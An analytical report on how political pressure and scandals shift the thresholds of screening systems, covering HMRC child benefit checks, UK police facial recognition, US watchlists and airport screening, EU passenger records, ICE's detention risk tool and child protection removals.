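The £3,200 does not measure the harm, because HMRC offered compensation only to people who could show financial loss or distress, and many families would not have applied. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives about £45 a week, so seven weeks without payment would leave it about £315 short. HMRC backdated the payments when it restored them, which limited the lasting loss, but a family might have borrowed or missed a bill in the meantime. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long eligible families had waited on average. It said complaints had remained low, but its figures combined all its child benefit checks.

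### Savings targets or plain administration?

The direct evidence mostly suggests administrative causes. The workshop moved the employment check because staff were transferred late, and the longer data period was an accident. Nothing in the audit suggests that a minister or senior official ordered HMRC to tolerate more false positives. Marks told the Treasury Committee that staff had wanted to "streamline" the expansion and had wrongly judged that moving the check would make no material difference. HMRC also brought back a simpler version of the check within weeks of noticing the problem, which it would have had less reason to do if it had wanted the extra suspensions.

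Savings targets help explain why HMRC went ahead without the staff it needed. Livermore (2025) told Parliament in *Child Benefit* that the government had announced the scheme in its Autumn Budget of 2024, with 180 extra counter-fraud staff and expected savings of £350 million. For the first year, HMRC assumed that it would find 20,475 ineligible claims and save £128 million. At the pilot's success rate, that meant investigating about 38,000 matches, nine times as many as in the pilot. HMRC could have written to families before stopping their money, waited for experienced staff or opened fewer cases, but either of the last two would have put the first year's savings at risk. No witness has said that HMRC pressed on for this reason, so the link is an inference, and the evidence for it is weaker than the Dutch testimony about pressure on the benefits office.

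HMRC's performance measures made the change harder to see. Managers tracked losses prevented and the number of ineligible claims, but had no targets for how the scheme treated claimants. The National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26* (2026) records that auditors have also qualified HMRC's accounts, most recently for 2025–26, partly because of child benefit overpayments. These include payments to every ineligible claimant HMRC misses, but a wrongful suspension that it later reverses does not add to them. On 4 November 2025, when at least 12,000 cases were still open, the minister Dan Tomlinson told the House of Commons that "a very small number of claimants" had wrongly lost their benefit. In the same answer, reported in Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025), he put the expected savings at £350 million.

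### The second rollout

HMRC restarted in March 2026, with only 50 new enquiries a week at first. It now checks employment before contacting anyone, and it has added ferry and Channel Tunnel records to the flight data. It leaves out Northern Irish claimants who travelled to Ireland, and parents whose child was born after their absence. The first form has at most 18 questions. Most importantly, HMRC no longer suspends payments at the start. Families have a month to reply. If they don't, HMRC suspends payments and waits another month before making a final decision.

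This makes a false positive much less harmful, since an eligible family that replies in time keeps its income. It also costs little. A month's benefit for two children is about £195, so paying all 9,300 ineligible claimants in the first rollout for an extra month would have cost about £1.8 million, or 3 percent of the estimated savings.

The National Audit Office urged HMRC to keep trying new ways of finding fraud. It recommended that HMRC state how much risk it will accept, and reassess a scheme's risks, costs and benefits if it cannot staff the scheme as planned. It also recommended measuring claimants' experience alongside the savings, and analysing how the risk of fraud and error differs between groups of claimants.

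In his letter of September 2026, Marks accepted all the recommendations. By late July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed enquiries had found the claimant ineligible. That is close to the 50 percent that, according to Marks, the government's official forecaster had assumed, but most cases were still open, so the final share could be quite different.

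Marks also expected the scheme to save less than £350 million. To limit the shortfall, HMRC was considering a longer period for identifying people who might have left the country. The 2025 rollout had lengthened this period by accident. This time HMRC told Parliament in advance and promised not to open enquiries into absences that ended before the benefit began. HMRC is openly letting the savings estimate influence whom the system flags. Marks assured the committee that any change would stay within HMRC's existing agreement with the Home Office, but the accidental change in 2025 had also stayed within it.

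## How have thresholds moved in police, airport and border screening?

In the autumn of 2024, British police chiefs raised the threshold of a national screening system after learning that it wrongly matched some groups of people far more often than others. They reversed the change the next month, after police forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

Retrospective facial recognition compares a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a still from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software scores how similar the faces are and returns the people whose scores exceed the threshold. If the suspect is not in the database, anyone it returns is a false positive.

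In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey drew on internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council. In September 2024 the council learned that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. It ordered a threshold high enough to reduce the bias significantly. The share of searches that returned a possible match then fell from 56 to 14 percent, or from about 14,000 to 3,500 a month at the usual rate of 25,000 searches. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave them little of use.

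### What the laboratory measured

The warning came from tests by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. The published version, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), describes searches for 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, among about 180,000 custody photographs. The volunteer's photograph was in the collection for 3,513 searches and absent for 3,914. The table gives the share of searches in which the software found the right person when the photograph was there, and the share in which it returned someone else when it was not.

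| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all | False match, Black women | False match, white women | False match, white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lowers the correct match rate by 1.6 percentage points, which harms crime victims of every kind. Nearly all the reduction in false matches benefits Black and Asian people, because white people already had almost none. A chief constable who considers only the average false match rate is therefore weighing a different trade-off from the one Black women face.

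The police and the Home Office, the interior ministry, refuse to say which threshold they now use. The government's *Summary* (2025) of the tests reports that the operational setting finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches. On the laboratory's images, that rate suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where at least 2.7 percent of searches for an absent person produce a false match.

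The laboratory results do not explain why the police lost so many leads. Even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 reduced correct matches by only 8 percentage points in the tests, but police use lost three-quarters of the results. One possible reason is that many of the lost results were false. The real database is about a hundred times larger than the test collection, so every search has more chances to find a lookalike. Another is that real images are worse than the volunteers' clear photographs, so true matches score lower. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that many custody photographs in national databases are too poor for effective matching.

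If most of the lost leads were false, the higher threshold saved detectives' time and protected innocent people, but if most were true, it let thousands of suspects go unidentified. A count of how many earlier leads had identified the right person would largely settle the question, but no such count is public. The forces based their complaint on the number of searches that returned a result, which rises with false matches as well as true ones.

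### Who decided, and who knew

In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Jones (2026) says that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the police chiefs' council, and that the Home Office issues no guidance on it. The chief constable is supposed to balance fairness against the "operational imperative" to find true matches. In an earlier answer, Jones said that the Home Office had the draft findings in March 2024 and that ministers first heard of the bias in October, the month of the reversal. There is no evidence that ministers asked for the reversal. The pressure on record came from police forces, which lose leads when the threshold rises.

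The data protection regulator, the ICO, which might have represented the people wrongly matched, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that another watchdog, the police inspectorate, was meanwhile pressing forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to check images from every investigation against the databases before closing it.

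When the findings became public, officials pointed out that trained staff check every possible match, a safeguard the laboratory had not tested. They had also bought a new algorithm that, according to Jones, can run at settings with no statistically significant bias. The police database currently runs version 5.5 of Cognitec's software. Cognitec told Biometric Update, in *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, that later versions are more accurate and much less biased.

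The replacement has been delayed. In December 2025 the Home Office expected it to become operational in 2026, but in November 2026 it said in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that the replacement would be available to forces "from next year". It also promised a law on police use of facial recognition, a binding code of practice and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plan but asked who would decide whether a particular use works and is acceptable, and how national technical standards would emerge. As of mid-November 2026 the government had not put the bill before Parliament, so it was unclear whether chief constables would still set the threshold alone.

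### Live cameras and a published setting

Live facial recognition scans passers-by and alerts nearby officers when a face resembles someone on a watchlist. The police publish the thresholds they use. A briefing by POST, Parliament's science and technology office, reports that some forces' systems are set at 0.6 and that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from London's Metropolitan Police in 2024–25 were correct. According to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, the Metropolitan Police treats 0.6 as a minimum and has used 0.64 since July 2024. South Wales Police also uses 0.64, and an officer who wants to go lower has to give a full rationale.

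According to ID Tech, 0.6 began as the default threshold in the software, which is made by the Japanese company NEC. The National Physical Laboratory's 2023 tests then gave the police a reason to keep it. Computer Weekly reports that at 0.6 the software would falsely match about one passer-by in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000 faces, and one in 60,000 against a list of 1,000. At 0.58 and 0.56, false matches became more common and fell disproportionately on Black people, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. The number of innocent people stopped therefore depends on the length of the watchlist as well as the threshold.

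Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* is unusual in setting out the trade-off between missed matches and false alarms. The force uses a threshold of 55, but its software comes from a different company than NEC, and the two scales are not comparable. The police's chief scientific adviser told the force not to raise the threshold, because it would then miss offenders who threaten the public. Lowering it to 51 would identify 1.7 percent more people on the watchlist and raise the proportion of false alarms by 0.23 percent. He thought that was "not necessarily worth" it.

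Suppose these are shares of the listed and unlisted people who walk past, and that one passer-by in 1,000 is on the list. Among 100,000 people, the lower setting would find between one and two more wanted people and produce about 230 more false alerts, or 135 for each extra person found. Essex could debate whether that was too many because it had measured both missed matches and false alerts.

Jones confirmed in February 2026 that no minister had set a limit on the share of people wrongly identified, although national police guidance requires fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces scanned. Forces have their own reasons to be cautious with live cameras, because someone wrongly matched by one is standing in front of an officer and knows what has happened, while someone wrongly returned by a database search usually never finds out. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, took the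 Metropolitan Police to court after a live camera wrongly matched him and officers held him for what he says was 30 minutes.

Misses in live use are harder to count because nobody knows how many wanted people walk past the cameras unrecognised. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) describes a trial on London's railways in which police scanned more than 500,000 faces, got one false match and made no arrests directly from the technology. These results don't show whether almost nobody on the watchlist passed the cameras or the system missed those who did.

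### American watchlists after December 2009

On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner approaching Detroit with explosives hidden in his underwear. His father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria about him the month before. Officials had entered him in an intelligence database of about 550,000 people, but had not put him on the smaller watchlist used to screen travellers or on the No Fly List, which then had about 4,000 names.

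A White House review in January 2010 concluded that the government had enough information to potentially disrupt the plot, but that analysts had failed to put it together. In signal detection terms, that is mainly a failure of discrimination. The government tried to improve how agencies combined their information, but it also lowered the threshold for putting someone on the watchlist. New guidance took effect in July 2010, and officials told the Washington Post that December that a single credible tip could now be enough.

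The Associated Press reported in early 2012 that the No Fly List had more than doubled in a year, to about 21,000 names. By August 2013 it had reached 47,000, according to documents The Intercept published in 2014. Some of this growth came from widening the target beyond threats to aviation, so the totals don't measure how much the standard of evidence also fell.

Officials had some information on both kinds of error before the attack. In May 2009 the Justice Department's inspector general checked samples of the FBI's terrorism cases and found that the FBI had failed to nominate suspects for the watchlist in 15 percent of the cases where it should have, and had failed to remove people in 8 percent of the closed cases where it should have. But nobody had comparable figures for the effect of the new standard. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office recommended that the agencies regularly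 assess the effects of the changes they had made since the attack, including the effects on travellers.

Unlike the widely known miss, the false positives were nearly invisible, because the government would neither confirm nor deny that anyone was on the list. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian student at Stanford, spent years in court before a judge found in 2014 that an FBI agent had put her on the No Fly List by filling in a form incorrectly. Another ruling that year found the procedure for challenging a listing inadequate, and the government began telling Americans who had been barred from flying whether they were on the list. That made mistakes easier to contest but did not raise the standard of evidence for adding a name.

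### Airport checkpoints in 2015 and 2016

Almost every passenger whom officers search at an airport checkpoint is harmless, so nearly all flags are false positives. Their most visible effect is a longer queue. The government can measure how often screening misses weapons and bombs by sending in undercover testers with mock ones.

In June 2015 ABC News reported that testers had got past Transportation Security Administration (TSA) officers in 67 of 70 attempts. The homeland security secretary, Jeh Johnson, removed the agency's acting head and ordered retraining and more manual searches. Peter Neffenger, who took over in July, told Congress that the agency had put too much weight on moving passengers quickly. He stopped the agency from sending some passengers who had not been vetted in advance through the faster lanes meant for trusted travellers.

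By the spring of 2016, television news was showing the long airport queues that stricter screening had helped cause. Passenger numbers had grown, the TSA had several thousand fewer screeners than a few years before, and waits at some airports exceeded two hours. American Airlines told Congress that about 70,000 of its customers had missed flights that year because of the queues. Airlines, unlike individual passengers, could count the delays and lobby about them. In May the TSA replaced its head of security operations, and Congress let it move $34 million to pay for overtime and 768 new officers.

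The second push mostly added capacity, so this fits Hammond's cycle only in part. Johnson said publicly that he would not compromise security to shorten the lines. The agency did relax some checks, but in at least one case it replaced one source of evidence with another, letting passengers keep their shoes on after a dog had sniffed them for explosives. Lines shortened over the summer. When undercover testers returned in 2017, ABC News reported a failure rate of around 80 percent. The first push had therefore improved detection less than one would expect from the longer lines, although the details of both sets of tests are secret and their difficulty may have differed.

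The agency also has to decide which passengers get a lighter check. Its experts told Scurich, John and Burns, who wrote *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, that it uses no fixed cut-off. A better risk score makes a passenger more likely to get the fast lane but doesn't guarantee it, so that an attacker cannot count on it. Scurich and colleagues had no data on d′, the measure of how well the scores separate riskier passengers from low-risk ones. If d′ were 1, a rule that let just 1 percent of the riskier passengers into the fast lane would keep out about 90 percent of the low-risk ones. If d′ were 2, it would keep out about 63 percent. Without knowing d′, an official cannot tell how many low-risk passengers a given level of caution delays.

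### European passenger records

Airlines flying into or out of the European Union send each passenger's booking record to a government unit, which compares it with police databases and with set criteria for spotting terrorists and serious criminals. A committee of the European Parliament rejected the plan in 2013 on civil liberties grounds. Parliament and the member states adopted it in April 2016, after the attacks in Paris and Brussels. Here political pressure created a new screening system instead of moving the threshold of an old one.

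In June 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a Belgian human rights group's challenge to the law (case C-817/19). The court had unusually good information about false positives, because the law requires a person to review every automated hit and the European Commission had collected the results. In 2018 and 2019, reviewers rejected the hits for at least five out of six people the automated checks flagged. The Commission also reported that the checks flagged 0.59 percent of passengers in 2019. These figures suggest that the system wrongly flagged about one passenger in 200. There was no matching count of the criminals it missed.

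The judges accepted that false positives and possible misses limited the system's usefulness, but found it still suitable for fighting terrorism and serious crime. They allowed it to continue within narrower limits. Governments may apply it to all flights within the EU only when they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. The criteria must take account of facts that point to a passenger's innocence as well as guilt.

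The court also ruled out self-learning systems that change the criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention and review. It pointed out that the law requires criteria "determined" in advance. It also reasoned that if nobody could tell why a program had flagged a passenger, a reviewer could not check the hit properly and the passenger could not effectively challenge it in court. Governments can still choose a strict or a lenient threshold, but the ruling stops the balance of errors from drifting as a model retrains itself, which could otherwise happen without any official noticing.

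### Does human review catch the false positives?

British officials answer criticism of false matches by pointing out that software never decides to arrest anyone. The European figures partly support this argument, because reviewers there stopped most of the false hits before the units passed them to the police. But by then an official has already examined an innocent traveller's records, and the rejected hits do not show how many of the remaining hits were wrong.

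Face matches are harder to review than passenger hits. A person checking a passenger hit can often use information the software did not, such as a date of birth that rules out a namesake, but an officer checking a face match starts by making the same comparison as the software. A search of 19 million photographs also returns the strangers who look most like the suspect, so the officer sees the hardest cases. The software and the officer are therefore likely to make mistakes on the same faces, unlike the two independent reviewers in the NASA example.

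Under the official rules, a match is intelligence, not evidence, and police must make further enquiries before taking any action. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know this, and that some did not always make enough enquiries before acting on a match. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), citing the Guardian, adds that officers had relied too heavily on results in a small number of cases. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reports that police in Jacksonville, Florida, made wrongful arrests after treating possible matches as sufficient grounds for an arrest.

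The police chiefs' documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from database searches as of November 2025. Two months later, Thames Valley Police had Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, arrested at home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that he was held for almost ten hours, although he offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton that day. He says the man in the security footage looked about ten years younger and had no beard. The force replied that officers had made their own visual comparison and judged that he matched, so the human check took place but did not catch the error.

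One case cannot establish an error rate, and some mistakes would happen under any procedure with 25,000 searches a month. The absence of earlier reports is also weak evidence, because errors are reported only if forces recognise and record them. Choudhury's photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021. Thames Valley Police conceded that bias in the software may have contributed to the second arrest. An officer told Choudhury that he saw no need to raise the case as a lesson for the wider organisation, because the technology was already under review.

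## What happens when a government changes which answers a risk tool may give?

In June 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed the software that advises its officers whether to detain the immigrants they arrest. The software had been able to recommend release, but after the change it could only recommend detention or leave the decision to a supervisor, however low the risk. Officers and supervisors could still release people, but they did so about half as often as before.

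The software, called the Risk Classification Assessment, was in use nationwide by January 2013 and guided at least 350,000 decisions a year. Immigration detention is civil, so the government may use it to make people attend their hearings or to protect the public, but not to punish. The Obama administration introduced the tool to limit detention to people who might miss their hearings or endanger the public. A false positive is someone ICE detains who would have attended her hearings and harmed nobody. A miss is someone ICE releases who then disappears or commits a crime.

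### What the tool scored

ICE first told researchers that it had no records explaining how the tool reached its recommendations. The government released more than 1,700 pages after Evans and Koulish sued, and their paper *Manipulating Risk* (2020) uses those pages to describe the tool's rules.

The tool gave each person one score for danger and another for flight risk. A charge or conviction added 2 to 7 points for danger, depending on severity. A charge of drink-driving or domestic violence added 7, even without a conviction. In the first version, a danger score of 4 or less counted as low and 12 or more as high. The flight-risk score rose with warning signs, such as 5 points for a final deportation order, and fell with ties to the community, such as 2 points for having an American child. A flight-risk score of −5 or less counted as low and 2 or more as high.

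The law requires ICE to detain some immigrants, such as those with certain convictions, whatever their scores. For most others, the two ratings together determined the recommendation. "Bond" in the table means that ICE detains the person but releases her if she pays a deposit, which she loses if she absconds. "Supervisor" means the tool makes no recommendation.

| Danger | Flight risk | 2012–2013 | 2014 | From February 2015 |
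|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor | Release | Supervisor |
| Low | High | Bond | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor | Supervisor | Detain |
| Medium | High | Bond | Bond | Detain |
| High | Low | Bond | Bond | Detain |
| High | Medium or high | Bond | Detain | Detain |

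Evans and Koulish also asked for the data behind the choice of factors and weights but received none, so nobody outside the government knows how well the scores separate people who would abscond from people who would not. Detention also hides the tool's false positives, because a detained person has no chance to show that they would not have absconded. Jailing defendants before trial hides a judge's false positives in the same way.

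### How the rules followed policy

*The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) examines 1.4 million assessments made between 2012 and October 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the risk tool. Around the 2012 election, officers disagreed with about 30 percent of its recommendations. They objected more often to low-risk ratings than to high-risk ones. ICE kept editing the tool, partly to reduce this disagreement.

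In January 2014, ICE edited the tool so that supervisors would overrule fewer of its recommendations. This meant adjusting the tool to fit the habits of the officers it was supposed to constrain. ICE lowered the cutoffs for medium and high danger, so that more people with criminal records would fall into the categories that supervisors preferred to detain. It also gave more weight to community ties, so that the tool would recommend release for more people without records.

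The edits of February 2015 came instead from new deportation priorities that President Obama had announced in November 2014, which put recent arrivals near the top. ICE rewrote the flight-risk score to match. Entering the country without permission after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points, enough for a high rating unless other factors offset it. Having a lawyer or a history of absconding no longer affected the score.

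Two invented cases show the effect. In the first, a woman with no criminal record crossed the border a year before her arrest. She has a lawyer and an American baby, and has lived with her family at one address for most of that year. The 2013 rules give her a low score of −5, and the tool recommends release. The 2015 rules give her a high score of 11, and the tool leaves her case to a supervisor. In the second, a man entered in 2005, was ordered to leave in 2010 and went into hiding. The 2013 rules give him a high score of 6, and the tool recommends detention. The 2015 rules give him a low score of 1, and the tool recommends release if he has no criminal record.

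Recent arrivals may be more likely to abscond, since many have had little time to settle. But when one factor is worth 14 points, almost nothing else about the person can affect the score, and it is hard to defend a measure of flight risk that ignores an earlier escape. Evans and Koulish conclude that the score had come to measure how much the administration wanted to deport someone. The new rules were not harsher for everyone, as the man's case shows, and ICE also stopped counting minor traffic offences towards danger.

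The same update ended bond recommendations. The *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), written for a lawsuit against ICE, gives figures that suggest how much this mattered. In 2013, ICE's New York office offered bond to 22 percent of the people it assessed. From 2016 to September 2019, it offered bond in seven of more than 9,400 cases, although officers could still offer it on their own initiative.

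The share of people the New York office detained without bond rose from 60 percent in 2014 to 92 percent in 2015, two years before the tool stopped recommending release. The software may not explain all of that rise. The number of cases fell by half that year, as one would expect if ICE was concentrating on its new priorities, so the people it assessed in 2015 may have had more serious records.

### The removal of "release"

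In January 2017 President Trump signed an executive order on border security that called for an end to "catch and release", the practice of letting immigrants go while they wait for a hearing. On 5 June, ICE removed the release recommendation from its risk assessment tool. The change became widely known only when Reuters reported it a year later. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, then said it had made the change to align ICE's processes with the order, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. This is the plainest official statement in this history that a political decision changed a screening tool.

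An ICE spokesman added that the tool could still make recommendations on bond. This conflicts with the rules that Evans and Koulish obtained and with the New York data, which contain no bond recommendation after 13 February 2015. He also said, correctly, that officers always made the final decision, but that doesn't show how much the recommendation influenced them.

David Hausman, who wrote the New York declaration, later measured that influence in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (2025). He used ICE's records of what the tool recommended and what officers and supervisors then decided, and compared decisions shortly before and after 5 June 2017, a method called regression discontinuity in time. If ICE had been growing stricter month by month, releases would have declined gradually. A sudden drop at that date suggests that something changed then.

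He found such a drop, with releases, including those on bond, falling from about 10 percent of decisions to about 5 percent. The tool now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, and officers followed its recommendations nearly as often as before. They ordered release against its recommendation slightly more often, but supervisors became more likely to overrule those decisions.

Even before the change, ICE officers rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release and almost none of its recommendations to detain. Judges who set bail in criminal courts reject recommendations to detain more often. In one example Hausman gives, they overrode more than half. He suggests that ICE officers may be more compliant because they answer to supervisors and lack a judge's independence.

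The halving is the combined effect of several changes. On the same day, ICE altered the flight-risk scores and made the tool refer two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors. Hausman cannot say how much of the drop came from the new scores and how much from the new recommendations. His records lack demographic details, so he could not test whether the change affected some nationalities more than others. Managers may also have given officers new instructions at the same time, which would produce the same sudden drop.

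### Did the software drive the decisions or record them?

Officers were disagreeing with the tool more often even before ICE edited it. Koulish and Calvo found that officers' rate of disagreement more than tripled as the 2016 election approached, from about 4 percent to almost 14 percent, while the rules stayed the same. The rate also shifted measurably in the days after the officers' union endorsed Trump. Their data end before he took office. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, examine the later period in New York and date the new wave of disagreement there to February 2017. They argue that the June edit formalised a no-release policy that officers had already started.

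The declaration's yearly figures for New York support them. The table covers people whom the tool rated low on both danger and flight risk.

| Year | People rated low on both | Tool recommended release | ICE released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 56 | 62 |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 179 |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 29 |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 47 |
| 2017 | 244 | 148 | 33 |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 5 |
| 2019, to September | 70 | 0 | 2 |

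All 148 release recommendations in 2017 came before the June edit, and ICE rejected at least 115 of them. The New York office was therefore detaining most low-risk people even while the tool was still recommending release. In 2018, after the edit, the tool left 144 of the 163 low-risk cases to a supervisor rather than recommending detention, and ICE still released only five people.

New York's officers, then, had largely changed their practice before the software changed. But if the tool had only recorded what officers were already doing, changing it could not have produced the sudden national drop that Hausman found. Most likely, the officers and the tool influenced each other. Officers' resistance led ICE to make the tool stricter in 2014, and the new president's policy encouraged more resistance in early 2017. The June edit then extended that policy to offices and officers who had still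 been following the advice to release. While the tool recommended release, each rejection left a written disagreement that researchers could count. After the edit, officers could detain a low-risk person without contradicting the tool, so researchers lost that evidence.

### Recommendations as protection from blame

Kentucky provides a cleaner test of the effect of a recommendation. Judges there had long received a score predicting whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants with low or moderate scores. The scoring method did not change, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about any defendant.

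Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found by two methods that the recommendation made judges about 50 percent more likely to set lenient terms. She first compared the change in bail decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, and found a rise of 10 to 15 percentage points. She then compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it, subtracting the gap between them before June 2011.

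Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge takes for an error. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature that approved it, but one who went against it takes more of the blame herself.

The rule for the best threshold shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose an ICE supervisor faces 1 unit of blame for detaining someone needlessly and 20 units for releasing someone who then absconds or commits a crime. If she considers only her own interests, she should detain anyone whose risk is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. If the tool recommended release, the blame for a bad release might fall to 5 units, which would raise her threshold to 17 percent. If it recommended detention and she overruled it, that blame might grow to 40 units, which would lower her threshold to 2.4 percent.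 She would release a man with a 10 percent risk only if the tool recommended it, so deleting that recommendation would lead her to detain him even though she knew the same things about him.

The Kentucky result shows that such tools can influence people in ways other than informing them. It does not prove that blame is the reason, because judges may have read the recommendation as a statement of what the legislature wanted, or found it easier to accept a default. Albright also found that Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with the same scores, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants followed the recommendation less. She suggests that the recommendation gave those judges less political cover.

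Some of ICE's records fit the blame explanation. Koulish and Calvo found that officers disputed low ratings for danger more often than low ratings for flight risk, and a released immigrant who commits a crime is worse for an officer's career than one who disappears. Other people bear the burden of needless detention. Taxpayers paid $208 a night for each detainee in 2018, and the detainee might lose a job or a home.

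Official oversight has also pushed toward detention. A 2024 report by the department's inspector general, summarised in HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, examined 11,754 people whom ICE had released over two years against the tool's recommendation to detain them. In 71 percent of a sample, staff had not adequately justified the release. The summary gives no comparable figure for low-risk people whom ICE detained. According to the summary, the tool had rated 11,608 of those released a high flight risk. That rating is hard to interpret because, under the 2015 rules, a recent entry date was usually enough to produce it.

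### The lawsuit and the tool today

In February 2020 the New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid group, sued ICE, arguing that the law requires an individual decision about each person and that its New York office was detaining almost everyone. According to The Intercept, they asked the court to declare the tool unlawful and to have people reassess the detainees. It also reported that the algorithm's recommendations to detain low-risk people had risen from 53 to 97 percent. Hausman's declaration shows that these figures, which he puts at 53 and 96 percent, describe ICE staff's final decisions.

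According to the lawsuit, immigration judges released about 40 percent of ICE's detainees on bond when they heard their cases, often after the detainees had waited weeks or months. That suggests many false positives, though a judge's decision to release someone does not prove that the person would have attended their hearings. In the spring of 2020 the court issued a preliminary injunction that ordered only the New York office to stop its no-release practice.

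Officers in many places had stopped using the tool consistently. The inspector general found that ICE had not run it for a third of the people it detained in fiscal 2023. The New York office assessed everyone, while Denver assessed a quarter. The office that oversaw the tool had disbanded in January 2017, five months before the release recommendation disappeared, and ICE had not given the job to anyone else.

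Little is publicly known about how ICE used the tool in 2025 and 2026, and the tool may now matter less. *From Courthouse Arrests to 'Re-Detentions,' ICE's Tactics Test Legal Limits* (Lartey, 2026) reports a record 491,000 arrests in fiscal 2026. The administration's "mandatory detention" policy also treats many immigrants as ineligible for release on bond. If ICE classifies someone as ineligible at the start, her flight-risk and danger scores have little effect on whether it detains her. *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* (Villagran, 2026) reports that hundreds of federal judges have ruled against the policy. The Supreme Court may decide whether it is lawful.

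## How do child deaths and scandals move the line in child protection?

In child protection, a false positive means taking a child into care from a home that was safe enough, and a miss means leaving a child in a home where someone then harms them. If the child dies, newspapers can report the miss in detail once the trial begins. They seldom hear about needless removals, because family courts often sit in private.

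Seven-year-old Nixzmary Brown died after a beating at her family's home in Brooklyn in January 2006. New York's child welfare agency had investigated two reports about the family and left her in the home. *Government Reactions to Tragedy* (Heath, 2023) describes the response. The New York Post put the story on its front page nine days in a row. The agency disciplined six workers, and the mayor provided $16 million for staff and training. Removals of children from their homes nearly doubled, from 1,944 in 2005 to 3,876 in 2006, and stayed almost that high for five years. More than 50 children known to the agency have died each year since 2011, but none of those deaths led to a similar rise.

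### How agencies react to publicised deaths

Heath's working paper tests whether agencies across the United States behave the same way. Its model of a good investigator sets the best threshold as signal detection theory does, except that it also counts the harm of removal to children who needed to be removed. Under this model, the amount of press coverage should not change the threshold, and one more death should hardly change it, because investigators have already seen thousands of cases and maltreatment kills about three children a month in the average state.

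To find publicised deaths, Heath searched the archives of 108 local newspapers from 1999 to 2019 for months with exceptionally heavy coverage of children killed by maltreatment. The search produced 60 events. For the two years before and after each event, Heath compared removals in that place with removals in places that had no such event around that time. The sample of 44 states and 11 large counties covered 82 percent of American children under ten.

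After a heavily covered death, the rate of first-time removals of children under ten rose 19 percent, and the increase lasted at least two years. In years without such a death, the removal rate fell by 1.8 percent on average. Deaths with little coverage had no detectable effect. Among the heavily covered deaths, those that reached a newspaper's first five pages raised removals by 23 percent. The others were followed by an increase of about 6 percent, which could have been chance.

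Coverage of a child's death depended partly on what else was in the news, though a death might also get more coverage because it exposes a worse failure, which could justify a bigger reaction. None of the heavy-coverage months coincided with a local team's appearance in a national final, a local mass shooting or a weather emergency. The public didn't report noticeably more families after the heavily covered deaths. Most of the increase in removals came from the agencies, which removed about 10 percent more children for each report they accepted for investigation.

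The extra removals were concentrated among higher-risk children. Heath estimated each investigated child's risk of facing another investigation within six months if left at home. Removals rose by 30 percent among the riskiest tenth of children and did not rise among the four lowest tenths. In the 15 places with hospital data, injury admissions among children on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, fell by about one for every six additional removals. Agencies may have used the extra money and attention to examine dangerous cases more carefully, which would have made them better at distinguishing those cases from safer ones.

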